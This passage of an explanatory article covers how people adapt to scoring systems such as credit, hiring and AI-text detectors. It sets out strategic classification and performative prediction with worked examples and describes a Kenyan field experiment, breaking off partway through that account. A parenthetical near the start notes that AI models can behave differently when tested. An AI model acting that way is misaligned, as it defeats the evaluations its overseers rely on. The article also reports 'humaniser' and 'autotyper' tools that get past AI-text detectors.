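# When people adapt to an AI evaluator: why validation before deployment can stop holding, and which tests stay informative

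## How a test before deployment supports a claim, and how adaptation undermines it

An AI evaluator is a system that scores, ranks or screens people or their work, so that its output affects what they get. Banks use such systems to decide on loans, employers to sort job applicants, tax authorities to choose whom to audit. At the centre of each one is a decision rule, which turns what the system observes about a person into a score or a decision. Each observed input, such as a reported income, is a feature. Developers usually test the rule before launch on records of past cases, and the people in those records had no reason to respond to it. Once the scores carry consequences, some people do respond. Adaptation means any change in behaviour or reporting that the use of the rule brings about, and it can leave a carefully tested system much less accurate than its test suggested. (AI models that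 behave differently under test raise a separate question.)

Software that detects AI-written text is a current example. A developer can collect several thousand essays, some by students and some by language models, and measure how often the detector tells them apart. The detector may do very well, but the students in the sample were not trying to get past it, and nobody had disguised the machine-written essays. In a school that uses the detector, students have a reason to disguise text and products to do it with. The Star's *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026) describes companies large and small using social media to promote tools for tricking teachers and detectors. *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point* (Constantin, 2026) reports that detectors are now beaten by "humanisers", which reword machine-written text to resemble a person's,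 and "autotypers", which type it out as a person would. The developer's figure, though accurate for the test essays, therefore no longer describes the essays that students hand in.

### What a held-out test measures

A developer builds a decision rule from past cases with known outcomes, such as borrowers who did or did not repay. The developer sets some of these cases aside, fits the rule to the rest, and then checks how often the rule is right about the cases set aside. This check, called the held-out test, matters because a flexible rule can reproduce the cases used to build it, including their chance patterns, and still do badly on new cases.

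If the held-out cases are a random draw from a population, accuracy on them estimates accuracy on the whole population, with a margin of error we can calculate. A rule that is right about 90% of 1,000 held-out cases is probably right about 88 to 92% of the population. With 100,000 cases, the margin shrinks to about a fifth of a percentage point.

The test supports a claim about the population that produced the records. Extending that claim to next year's applicants requires assuming that they will come from the same population and behave in the same way. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) states this assumption in statistical terms. Standard methods treat features and outcomes as draws from one fixed distribution that prediction does not change. More data of the same kind cannot test this assumption. A hundred thousand records of people who had never heard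 of the rule give a very precise estimate for such people, but they do not show how people will behave once they know about it.

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues make a similar point about machine learning in general in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026). People and institutions react when a system improves, but a fixed test set does not. The researchers call the resulting loss of performance the train-test-deploy gap. They also argue that the gap grows as a system exploits patterns in old data more aggressively, because others then have more reason to disturb those patterns. This second claim is based on theory, not measurement. How far it holds for a particular evaluator presumably depends on how easily people can change the features the evaluator relies on.

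### Four ways a launch can change the cases

People may change what they actually do. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025), a review of research on this kind of response, mentions loan applicants who open additional credit accounts before applying, and students who switch schools to get a better class rank. The records are accurate, since the accounts exist and the students did move, but the feature has become somewhat less informative. Suppose people with several accounts used to repay reliably because earlier lenders had vetted them. An account opened to raise a score is much weaker evidence that the applicant will repay.

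Sometimes people change what they report without changing their circumstances. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, imagine a hospital that predicts which patients will soon be readmitted and offers extra follow-up care to those at high risk. A patient who knows this and wants the care might exaggerate symptoms or a lack of support at home during the discharge interview. The hospital could catch some of this by checking the answers against an independent record, but the same check would not help with credit accounts that really exist.

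Deploying a system can also change which people it is used on. In another of Fybish and Susnjak's examples, a system that sorts patients by urgency changes the pattern of arrivals, while the medical link between symptoms and conditions stays the same. Accuracy can then fall even if nobody disguises anything. For example, a rule that is correct on 95% of simple cases and 70% of complicated ones is correct 90% of the time when a fifth of the cases are complicated, but 82.5% of the time when half are. A developer who knows the new mix can correct for this, but the correction fails if the newcomers differ in features that aren't recorded. People who apply because they have heard the system is lenient towards cases like theirs may match earlier applicants on every recorded feature and still have different outcomes.

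Intermediaries such as teachers, nurses and loan officers often control the information that reaches the evaluator, and may have reasons to change it. Trivedi and colleagues point out that when a company introduces automated screening, recruiters may shift their own criteria and personnel departments may revise their procedures to accommodate the tool or to counteract it. Schools have the longest record of this kind of adaptation. *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (Koretz, 2015) examines American school tests whose results count for or against schools and teachers, and traces inflated scores mainly to what teachers do in response. This can happen without formal penalties. The first study to identify inflated scores took place in a district where teachers felt strong pressure to raise scores but faced none of the tangible sanctions that later became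 common. Staff may therefore feel pressure to change a score even if the operator describes it as merely advisory.

All four of these are responses by people, but an evaluator can also affect outcomes through the consequences of the decision itself. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a bank that charges a high interest rate to an applicant with a poor score, which makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses an example about driving routes to note that data can also shift without anyone deliberately manipulating a measure. Mathematical models often cover these effects together with adaptation, but the remedies differ. For example, better verification of applicants' statements will not make a high-interest loan easier to repay.

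### Telling adaptation from ordinary drift

Accuracy also decays for reasons unrelated to the evaluator, such as a recession, an ageing population or a new disease. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish these external changes from internal ones, which result from the deployment. In their hospital example, the patient population would have aged anyway, but the pattern of arrivals changed because of the deployment. They use "drift" for both kinds of change. Ordinary drift is only the external kind, which, unlike adaptation, would have occurred even if the system had never launched.

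A developer who is worried about ordinary drift can build the rule on older records and test it on the most recent year. A sharp fall in accuracy gives some indication of how fast conditions are changing. But the rule was not in use that year either, so the test cannot measure adaptation. A shadow run has the same limit because it scores live cases without affecting anybody. An incentivised trial, in which participants gain real rewards from a good score, at least gives them a reason to respond.

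Retraining on fresh data usually restores a rule's accuracy after ordinary drift, until conditions change again. When people have adapted to the rule, however, the retrained version creates new incentives, and they may adapt to those too. An operator who sees accuracy fall after launch therefore needs to know the cause, but the fall alone does not reveal it, since a recession in the same month could produce the same decline. To tell the two causes apart, the operator needs to compare the results with those from places or groups where the system is not yet in use.

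### Gaming, improvement and test preparation

Adaptation can be gaming, which raises a person's score without changing the quality the score should measure, or improvement, which raises the score by raising that quality. In Podimata's school admissions examples, a student who switches schools for a better class rank has gamed the rule, while one who gets in by studying more has improved. The review connects this distinction to causation. Some features help produce the quality, so changing them changes it too, while others were only correlated with it in the old data.

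Gaming and improvement both change the population that the held-out test described, but they affect accuracy differently. When people game a rule, they raise their scores without improving the underlying quality, so the scores overstate what they can do. When people improve, a rule built on features that produce the quality may stay accurate as more people deservedly pass the threshold. An operator who makes every feature as hard to change as possible would block improvement as well as gaming.

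Test preparation shows how hard it is to draw the line. Koretz and colleagues sort it into types that range from teachers spending more time on instruction, working harder or finding better ways to teach, all of which help students learn more, to staff cheating. The disputed cases are in the middle, and Koretz distinguishes two of them.

Reallocation means moving effort towards the material that the test covers. Students do learn that material, and their answers may accurately reflect what they know about it. But a test samples only a small part of a subject. If the teaching time came from untested parts, the total score exaggerates the students' grasp of the whole subject. Whether this is improvement depends on what the score is for. The shift may be welcome if the tested topics matter most.

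Coaching focuses on incidental features of the test, such as its format or scoring guide. In Koretz's example, test writers like to give right-angled triangles whole-number sides such as 3, 4 and 5, and one preparation book advised students to memorise the common combinations. A student who does so can answer the question without understanding the Pythagorean theorem, so here even the answer to a single question is misleading. But coaching can also make scores more accurate, if it gives students practice with a format so unusual that it would otherwise pull their scores below what they can do.

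So we can't classify an adaptation from the change in behaviour alone. We first have to say what the score should measure, and operators are often vague about that.

In 1951, when little depended on American school tests, the test designer E. F. Lindquist warned that continued use of a test would tend to weaken the link between its scores and the achievement they stood for. In *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001) judged traditional validation methods inadequate for score gains that people make when much depends on the results.

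### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

Economists met the same problem in the 1970s, when a statistical relation that had looked sound on past data failed. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, had studied whether the amount of money people hold moves predictably with incomes and interest rates. His results, which the Bank published in 1970, suggested a quite stable relation. The Bank used them as one argument for ending direct controls on lending, since a stable relation would let it manage the money supply through interest rates. The new system began in 1971, and in 1972 and 1973 the Bank's preferred broad measure of money grew far faster than the relation implied. In the memoir *Whither Now?* (1997), Goodhart recalls that the relation broke down "within a couple of years of being estimated". Critics blamed lax monetary policy, but Goodhart attributes much of the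 failure to the change of system, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering far more attractive interest rates.

Similar relations were failing in other developed countries, and the worst failure was almost always in the measure of money that the central bank had chosen as its indicator. In Britain, the relation held for a narrower measure that the Bank of England had not preferred. In a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart jokingly claimed that any stable pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (reprinted in Goodhart 1984, *Problems of Monetary Management*). The Reserve Bank of Australia identifies this paper as the first reference to Goodhart's law.

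That wording is more careful than the popular version, Marilyn Strathern's 1997 restatement: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart described a tendency and gave no mechanism, speed or size for it. In the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (reposted 2018), Goodhart calls the remark a throwaway line based on limited observation. The entry adds that authorities that have set a target want to show success, so they may change their own behaviour or ignore manipulation they notice. The operator of an evaluator can have the same motive.

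The Lucas critique is a more demanding, deductive argument. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas (1976) considered the large statistical models that governments used to compare economic policies. The equations in these models summarise people's decisions about how much to save, invest or produce. People's best decisions depend on the conditions they expect, including policy. A new policy therefore changes their decisions, which in turn changes the equations.

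One of Lucas's examples concerns inflation and output. A producer who sees the price of a good rise cannot tell at once whether demand for that good has grown or all prices are going up. The producer guesses that growing demand is part of the cause, and makes more. In records from a period of steady average inflation, a statistician will therefore find a stable relation between unexpected price rises and higher output. But if a government permanently raises inflation to increase output, producers come to expect the higher rate, and the extra output disappears.

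The argument holds even if the original estimate was accurate. Lucas grants that the models forecast well in the short run, but he writes that using them to compare policies is invalid "regardless of the performance of these models over the sample period". A held-out test measures performance over the sample period, and launching an evaluator changes policy towards the people it scores, so even a perfect test result would not answer his objection.

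Lucas expected most adaptation to be slow, though some policies, such as an openly temporary tax surcharge, would change behaviour at once. High accuracy in an evaluator's first weeks after launch is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy in the second year. Lucas thought that if a policy follows a fixed rule that people understand, an observer has some hope of estimating how their behaviour varies with the rule. If the policy changes without announcement, people work it out gradually and unevenly, and their response is much harder to forecast. Policy makers who want to predict how citizens will respond, he concludes, "must take the latter into their confidence". That advice is hard to reconcile with the common practice of keeping a scoring rule secret to prevent gaming.

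## Two mathematical models of people responding to a decision rule

Goodhart and Lucas explained why a pattern in old records may fail once somebody acts on it. Computer scientists have built two models for calculating how badly a particular decision rule will fail. In strategic classification, individuals see the rule and change their features when the benefit outweighs the money or effort required. Performative prediction describes how the data a rule is applied to depend on which rule the operator deploys, without modeling people's motives.

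### The strategic classification game

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between an institution, called Jury, and the people it classifies, who are treated as a single player called Contestant. Jury moves first and publishes a decision rule that accepts or rejects people based on their features. Contestant studies the rule and may change anyone's features, though changes reduce its payoff. Jury then applies the rule to the changed features. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which the first player must commit to a choice and so has to anticipate how the other will reply.

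A cost function c(x, y) gives the cost to a person of changing their features from x to y. In the paper's opening example, a school could select pupils by the number of books in their homes, because it knows that children from homes with many books tend to do well. Parents who hear of this can fill an attic with unread books. Going from 50 books to 100 costs them the price of 50 books.

A person's best response is the set of features that maximizes the value of the resulting decision minus the cost of reaching those features. If people care only about acceptance, those who already pass change nothing. Everyone else finds the least costly change that would get them accepted, and makes it if it costs less than acceptance is worth. Jury wants its decisions to be right about people's original features, so any change counts as gaming, as with the books in the attic, which taught the child nothing.

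A small example shows how this affects a held-out test. Suppose that people's quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, that anyone at 0.5 or above is qualified, and that the feature equals quality in the old records. Acceptance gives a person a benefit of 1. Raising the feature by d takes effort equal to 5d on the same scale and doesn't change quality, so nobody raises it by more than 0.2, where the effort equals the benefit.

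A developer who tests cut-offs on the old records will choose 0.5, which classifies everyone correctly. After launch, the people between 0.3 and 0.5 raise their feature to 0.5 and pass. They make up 20% of the population and none of them is qualified, so accuracy drops to 80%. A cut-off of 0.7 does badly in the test because it rejects the qualified people between 0.5 and 0.7. After launch, those people raise their feature to 0.7, but the change is too large for anyone below 0.5, so the rule classifies everyone correctly. The test therefore ranks the two cut-offs in the wrong order, however many old records it uses.

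| Cut-off | Accuracy on old records | Accuracy after launch | Average cost to qualified people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 80% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 90% | 90% | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 80% | 100% | 0.2 |

With a single feature and a known cost, the institution only has to add 0.2 to the cut-off it would otherwise have used. With many features, the problem can become very hard. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for "separable" costs, where each state has its own cost, however a person reaches it. They prove that for costs in general, even getting close to the best achievable accuracy is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that separable costs require the move between any two sets of features to be free in at least one direction. That is plausible for books, since anyone can throw books away. It is odd for two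 loan applicants, one with a higher income and the other with a longer credit history, because one of them could then acquire the other's features for nothing.

### Who pays for a stricter rule

The cut-off of 0.7 works only because qualified people between 0.5 and 0.7 pay to get over it. They make up two fifths of the qualified and spend 0.5 each on average, so the average over all qualified people is the 0.2 in the table. Total spending in this example is the same under both cut-offs, but the higher one shifts it from unqualified people, who spend to get in, to qualified people, who spend to keep a place they would get free with a cut-off of 0.5 if nobody paid to raise their score.

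*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden of a rule as the average, over qualified people, of the least effort or expense each would need to pass it. The paper takes as its baseline the cut-off that would be best if nobody responded. It proves that if, once people respond, a rule is more accurate than this baseline, it also has a higher social burden.

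Their proof assumes that changes which make a good outcome more likely cost something, that larger changes of this kind cost more, and that changes for the worse are free. Under these conditions every rule, however complicated, has the same effect as some cut-off on the likelihood of a good outcome, because people aim for the cheapest point that passes. Lowering the cut-off below the naive one only lets in more people who are likelier to turn out badly than well. An institution that wants more accuracy therefore has to raise it, and this takes it further out of reach for qualified people. (In the worked example the likelihood jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point, which the theorem does not allow, but the trade-off is the same.)

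Earlier research had mostly looked at the naive cut-off and the most accurate one. Milli and colleagues argue that institutions should usually choose a cut-off in between. In the example, a cut-off of 0.6 gives half of the possible gain in accuracy with a quarter of the burden.

The burden can also fall unequally. Suppose a second group has the same spread of quality, but raising the feature by d costs its members 10d. With a cut-off of 0.7, their social burden is 0.4, twice that of the first group. Those between 0.5 and 0.6 are qualified but stay out, because the change would cost them more than acceptance is worth. Lowering the cut-off to 0.6 shrinks the difference in burden between the groups from 0.2 to 0.05. Milli and colleagues prove more generally, for two kinds of disadvantage, that the disadvantaged group bears more and that the gap widens as the institution becomes more accurate.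 They illustrate this with American credit scores.

Social burden leaves out some things that people care about. A bank that lends to many people who cannot repay may raise its rates for everybody, including the qualified, and the borrowers who default are worse off too. The theorem shows that robustness places a burden on qualified people, but it does not show that this burden is too high.

### Why old records cannot separate gaming from improvement

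The example changes if raising the feature raises quality by the same amount, as extra study might. The old records would look the same, but with a cut-off of 0.5, the people between 0.3 and 0.5 become qualified. The rule stays 100% accurate, and the qualified share of the population grows from 50% to 70%. A cut-off of 0.7 would be just as accurate, but the people who respond to it were already qualified, so the share stays at 50%. An operator should therefore prefer 0.7 if people will game the rule and 0.5 if they will improve, but cannot tell from the records which they will do.

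Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, make this point with a software company that screens applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Skilled programmers may contribute more, or contributing may make people more skilled. Both would produce the same correlation between contributions and skill, but an applicant who contributes more in order to get the job becomes a better programmer only in the second case.

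The paper defines the improvement that a rule induces as average quality after people have responded to the rule, minus average quality before. If the number is positive, the rule encourages improvement; otherwise, in the paper's terms, it encourages gaming. The result depends on how quality is measured. In the example where study works, both cut-offs produce an improvement of 0.02 on the scale from 0 to 1, because a fifth of the population rises by 0.1 on average. If quality means only whether a person is qualified (1) or not (0), the improvement is 0.2 with the cut-off of 0.5 and zero with the cut-off of 0.7. Calculating the improvement is a causal problem, because it requires knowing what each person's quality would have been had their features been different.

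Miller and colleagues show that an operator can go wrong by using only features that cause quality, because a feature that is merely a consequence of quality can also encourage improvement. A coding test, for example, measures a consequence of skill, and a higher mark does not make anyone a better programmer. But if the easiest way to get a higher mark is to learn to program, a rule based on the test alone still makes applicants more skilled. In the paper's numerical version, changing the cause and the consequence together takes less effort than changing the consequence alone, and average quality rises by the difference. So the operator needs to know how much effort each change takes, as well as which features cause quality.

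Their main theorem is that designing rules to encourage improvement is at least as hard as discovering causal structure. Anyone with a method that reliably produced such rules could use it to work out which variables cause which. The same is true of constructing the kind of cost function that Milli and colleagues rely on, because that requires knowing which changes make a good outcome more likely. Good design is still possible, because developers can get causal knowledge by experimenting. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) also describes work that uses a series of past published rules as a natural experiment, though only for predicting numbers, not for sorting people into classes.

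### Performative prediction

Strategic classification requires an account of each person's options, costs and knowledge. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) present a model that doesn't require this in *Performative Prediction*. In their model, θ (theta) represents the numbers that specify a rule, such as the weight on each feature. The distribution map D gives D(θ), the distribution of features and outcomes that results when an operator uses that rule. This distribution can reflect gaming, improvement, a change in who applies and the effects of the decisions themselves, such as the high interest rate that makes default more likely. Strategic classification is the special case in which D(θ) results from people's best responses under a cost function.

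The performative risk of a rule is its average error on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

The loss ℓ measures how wrong the rule is about one case. A held-out test also averages ℓ(z; θ), but over cases from before launch. The two averages agree if the distribution map is flat, meaning every rule produces the same data.

A performatively optimal rule has the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable rule is the best available rule for the data it produces, so an operator who retrains on those data gets the same rule back. The test for stability evaluates every alternative on the data the current rule has produced, while the test for optimality evaluates each alternative on the data that alternative would produce.

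The paper's own example keeps the arithmetic short. Each person has one feature x, which is either +1 or −1, and an outcome that is either 1 or 0. The probability of outcome 1 is 1/2 + μx + εθx, and the rule predicts 1/2 + θx. The number μ measures how informative the feature is in itself, and ε measures how strongly a prediction pulls the outcome towards it. Take μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.3. (The paper keeps ε strictly below 1/2 − μ. The value 0.3 sits exactly on that limit, and the probabilities below all remain valid.)

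Before any rule is launched, 70% of people with x = +1 and 30% of people with x = −1 have outcome 1. The rule θ = 0.2 predicts exactly these rates, so its average squared error on the old data is 0.21, the lowest possible. The rule θ = 0.5 predicts 100% and 0%, which is far too confident, and its error is 0.30. If θ = 0.2 is launched, its predictions move the rates to 76% and 24%, and its error falls to 0.186. If θ = 0.5 is launched instead, its predictions move the rates to 85% and 15%, and its error falls to 0.15.

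| Rule | Squared error on old data | Squared error after launch |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.2 (best on old data) | 0.21 | 0.186 |
| θ ≈ 0.286 (stable) | 0.217 | 0.168 |
| θ = 0.5 (optimal) | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The ranking reverses, as it did with the cut-offs, but here both rules have lower error after launch than in the test. If outcome 1 means repaying a loan, the overconfident rule has reduced its error by making its predictions come true. Half as many people with x = −1 repay as before, but an operator who watches only the error would see an improvement. With the opposite sign, ε = −0.3, a prediction makes the outcome it predicts less likely, and the error of the rule θ = 0.2 rises to 0.234. A change in accuracy after launch is therefore weak evidence of whether people are better or worse off.

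A pilot can hide this problem. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider predictions that influence both a sample, such as an app's current users, and the wider population of possible users. In their worst case, the sample responds in ways that make the predictions come true, while the population responds in ways that make them false, so the predictions look more accurate on the existing data than they will later prove to be.

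### When retraining settles down

Operators usually respond to changed data by refitting the rule. In the example, the best fit to data produced by a rule θ is 0.2 + 0.3θ. Starting without any rule, successive fits give 0.2, 0.26, 0.278 and 0.283, approaching the stable value μ/(1 − ε), about 0.286.

Perdomo and colleagues give general conditions for this to happen. They call a distribution map ε-sensitive if changing the rule by some amount changes the data by at most ε times that amount. The change in the rule is the ordinary distance between the two sets of numbers. The change in the data is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one would have to shift the cases to turn one distribution into the other. The theorem also involves two properties of the loss:

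- γ (gamma) is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves upwards as the rule moves away from the best fit. A high γ pins the best fit down firmly.
- β (beta) is an upper bound on how fast the slope of the loss can change when either the rule or the data change.

If ε is below γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable rule, whatever the starting point. Each round multiplies the distance to that rule by at most εβ/γ. In the example, γ and β are both 2, so ε has to be below 1, and with ε = 0.3 each round removes at least 70% of the remaining distance. A sharply curved loss helps successive rules converge, while a strong response of the data to each rule can slow or prevent convergence.

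Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. In another of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least 1/2, and 1 otherwise. This could describe a school that helps every pupil whose predicted risk of dropping out is at least 50%, always successfully, while all other pupils drop out. If the prediction is 1, nobody drops out, so retraining lowers it to 0. Then nobody gets help and everybody drops out, so retraining raises it back to 1, and the cycle repeats forever. The cycle occurs because the outcome jumps at the cut-off, and such jumps occur in practice. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite evidence from public schools in Wisconsin, where the chance of graduating jumps at the predicted probability below which a pupil gets extra support.

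Farina and Perdomo prove that an operator can still reach a form of stability, however people respond, even when no single stable rule exists. The operator retrains over many rounds, keeps the resulting rules, and draws one at random for each use. The retraining method has to be "no-regret", meaning that over time its average error approaches that of the best single rule in hindsight. But a randomised rule can treat identical applicants differently, which Podimata notes can be legally problematic.

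### Why a stable rule may still be a poor one

A stable rule ends the cycle of retraining, but stability guarantees little about accuracy. In the example with x = ±1, the stable rule has an error of 0.168 and the optimal one 0.15. Suppose an operator started with the optimal rule, θ = 0.5. The data would show it predicting 100% where the true rate was 85%. An analyst would call the rule overconfident and retrain it to θ = 0.35, which fits those data better. Once the new rule was in use, the error would rise to 0.159, and further retraining would raise it to 0.168, even though each step would look like a correction on the data available at the time.

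The cut-off example behaves similarly. The convergence theorem does not cover it, because a decision near a cut-off jumps from right to wrong, but we can follow the retraining by hand. After launch with a cut-off of 0.5, everyone who gamed the rule has a feature of exactly 0.5. An operator who retrains in steps of 0.01 raises the cut-off to 0.51 to exclude them. People respond, the operator raises it to 0.52, and this continues up to 0.6. At 0.6, half the people at the cut-off are qualified, so the operator gains nothing by excluding them. Retraining stops with 90% accuracy, although a cut-off of 0.7 would reach 100%.

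*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that the result can be much worse than this. In its example, the data consist of a single value, z = εθ, and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². The performative risk is then (γ/2 − εβ)θ², and the only stable rule is θ = 0. If ε is larger than γ/(2β), the coefficient of θ² is negative, so θ = 0 has the highest performative risk of any rule. Retraining still converges there as long as ε is below γ/β. With β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, retraining from θ = 1 gives 0.75, then 0.56, then 0.42, and the risk rises from −0.25 towards 0. (The loss is an abstract score that can be negative.) The example is artificial and isn't evidence of how often real systems behave like this, but it shows that retraining until nothing changes is not guaranteed to lead to a good rule.

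Good calibration, another common check, doesn't guarantee this either. A predictor is calibrated if, among the people to whom it gives a 70% chance, 70% have the outcome. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that operators can always efficiently find a predictor that matches the outcomes it helps to shape. Such a predictor is also stable, but it may be a very poor choice. Suppose the true probability is 0.01 higher than any prediction up to 0.5, and 0.01 lower than any prediction above it. A predictor that switches at random between 0.5 and a value slightly above 0.5 matches the outcomes almost perfectly. Yet its squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible here, because its predictions don't help identify who will have the outcome. A constant prediction of 0 or of 1 has an error of only 0.01. If the outcome is repaying a loan, almost nobody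 repays when the prediction is 0 and almost everybody repays when it is 1. Both predictions have the same squared error, so the operator has to decide which result is preferable.

Operators can check whether a rule is stable much more easily than whether it is optimal. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* explains that data from the current rule are enough to establish stability, but confirming optimality requires knowing what data every other rule would have produced. Monitoring a deployed system can therefore show whether its rule fits present conditions. To learn whether another rule would do better, the operator has to try other rules or make assumptions about the distribution map.

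Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, makes a strong assumption of this kind, that the average outcome is a fixed signal plus a constant multiple of the deployed prediction, as in the example with x = ±1. In that example the first three fits are 0.2, 0.26 and 0.278. The second change, 0.018, is 0.3 times the first, 0.06, so two rounds of retraining are enough to calculate ε. The operator can then calculate the stable rule directly, and in this example the optimal one too. Hardt also proves that a penalty on large predictions makes retraining converge even when the influence of the predictions is very strong. But the calculation of ε fails if the signal or the influence changes between rounds, for example because of a recession, so the operator still has to tell adaptation from ordinary drift.

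Lenders also never see whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that retraining on accepted applicants alone may never settle on a stable rule, and can end up arbitrarily far from the rule that complete data would give. The paper's remedy is to replace the missing outcomes with cautious bounds. This gets close to the stable rule, and closer as the lender observes more outcomes or knows more about the applicants it rejects.

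### How far the assumptions hold

The basic strategic model assumes that people know the rule exactly. Podimata calls this assumption "far from the truth", and operators often keep their rules secret to stop people learning them. In the cut-off example, if people know nothing about the rule, nobody moves and a cut-off of 0.5 stays 100% accurate. But secrecy can reduce accuracy when people have partial knowledge. Suppose the institution raises the cut-off to 0.7 without telling anyone, and everybody still believes it is 0.5. The qualified people between 0.5 and 0.7 see no need to do anything, so the rule rejects them and accuracy falls to 80%. Announcing the change would have kept accuracy at 100%.

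Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, find the same effect in a model where people arrive one after another and respond to a weighted average of past rules, as applicants might with last year's admission scores. Hiding the current rule can multiply the number of mistakes. The multiplier grows with the length of people's memory, and can be on the order of 10 if each rule counts 90% as much as the one after it. Under other conditions, the multiplier depends on how many different starting points lead to the same features. These are worst-case results and do not predict a typical lender's experience, but they weaken the idea that secrecy can only help and support Lucas's case for disclosure.

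The model also assumes that everybody responds precisely to the rule. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, replace this with a model in which people respond to a somewhat noisy version of the rule. They note that perfectly informed and rational people would produce sudden jumps in the data, like the crowd at exactly 0.5 and the empty stretch below it, and that we often do not observe such jumps. They also argue that the standard conclusions are brittle if even a small fraction of people do not respond strategically. The cut-off example is an extreme case of this, because the best cut-off is 0.5 if fewer than half of people respond and 0.7 if more than half do. An institution that slightly misjudges the share may therefore choose 0.5 when 0.7 is best, or the reverse.

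In both the basic game and the worked example, one person's response has no effect on anyone else's prospects. This cannot hold for class rank, where a student who moves up pushes others down, or for any employer with a fixed number of jobs. *Strategic Classification with Externalities* (Hossain, Micha and colleagues, 2024) lets people's changes affect one another. People then have to anticipate each other as well as the rule, so the paper analyses Nash equilibria, sets of choices that nobody would want to change given what the others do. Under certain assumptions, there is only one equilibrium, and an institution can learn an accurate rule from data. Without a unique equilibrium, the same rule could lead to several patterns of behaviour, and an institution that knew all the costs still could not tell which to expect.

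Performative prediction makes no assumption about what individuals know or whether they act independently, since the distribution map can account for both. Its basic form does assume that the response to a given rule is always the same. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* describes this as a lack of memory, meaning that people react to each rule as if it were the first one the operator had ever deployed. If people adapt slowly, as Lucas expected, data from the first month do not yet come from D(θ), and an operator who retrains every month is fitting each new rule to a response that is still incomplete. Extended versions of the model let the data depend on the whole history of rules, but they require knowing much more about how people respond over time.

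For a developer with a held-out test, the most important assumption is that the institution knows what it costs people to change their features. The cut-off of 0.7 is perfect if a change of d costs 5d. If it costs 4d, people can move by 0.25, some unqualified people pass, and accuracy is 95%. If it costs 10d, accuracy is 90%, and all the mistakes are qualified people whom the rule rejects. An institution that knows only that the cost is between 4d and 10d can raise its worst-case accuracy from 90% to 92.5% by using a cut-off of 0.675. Podimata describes research by Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld that also prepares for the worst cost in a range. They show that an institution that assumes a single cost has no general guarantee unless the assumption is exactly right.

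Hardt and colleagues were more optimistic about this. They tested their method on review spam from a Brazilian social network, using a cost function that was only roughly correct, and it beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming. However, they generated the gaming from their own model of spammers, so the test shows that the method tolerates moderate errors in the costs, but not whether real spammers behave as modeled.

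Theorists have also asked whether institutions can learn the costs, or at least the possible changes, from data. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) considers an institution that does not know which changes people can make, but has a list of candidate descriptions that includes the true one. The institution can learn an accurate rule, and needs only modestly more data as the list grows, provided that the number of alternatives open to each person is limited. Without that limit, even extremely easy learning problems can become impossible. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) confirms that a learnable problem can become unlearnable once people respond, even with very simple costs and a rule that everyone knows.

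The rule may also change people's costs. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) models a firm whose first rule affects, by an uncertain amount, what it costs people to respond to its second. For example, rewarding a test result may create a market for preparation courses, which lower the cost of gaming the next test. A single estimate of the costs would then go out of date, partly because the firm had used it successfully. The institution also needs some initial evidence about costs. Records of people who had no reason to respond contain almost none, so researchers in Kenya ran a field experiment to measure the costs.

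## A field experiment in Kenya that compared predicted and actual performance

Many Kenyans borrow small sums through smartphone apps. The lenders judge applicants partly by how they use their phones, and borrowers can learn which habits raise their credit limits. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) describes an experiment in Nairobi that imitated such an app. The researchers first paid people to change particular phone habits, to find out how hard each habit was to change. They then fitted a decision rule that took this difficulty into account, and compared it with a standard rule on people who could earn money by gaming either one. As far as the researchers know, nobody had tried this with real people before.

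### What the participants did

The researchers worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi. They had registered their design in advance with the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economic experiments. They expected about 1,200 participants, but a larger budget let them enrol 1,557 adults. Each participant installed an app called Smart Sensing, which recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as battery level and the number of calls and texts. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app offered each person a "challenge" every week and paid the rewards by mobile money.

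In control weeks, participants received a fixed sum regardless of how they used their phones. In the other weeks of the first stage, the app rewarded a single behaviour at a randomly chosen rate. One challenge paid 12 Kenyan shillings, then worth about 12 US cents, for each incoming call. A few challenges deducted money for each action instead.

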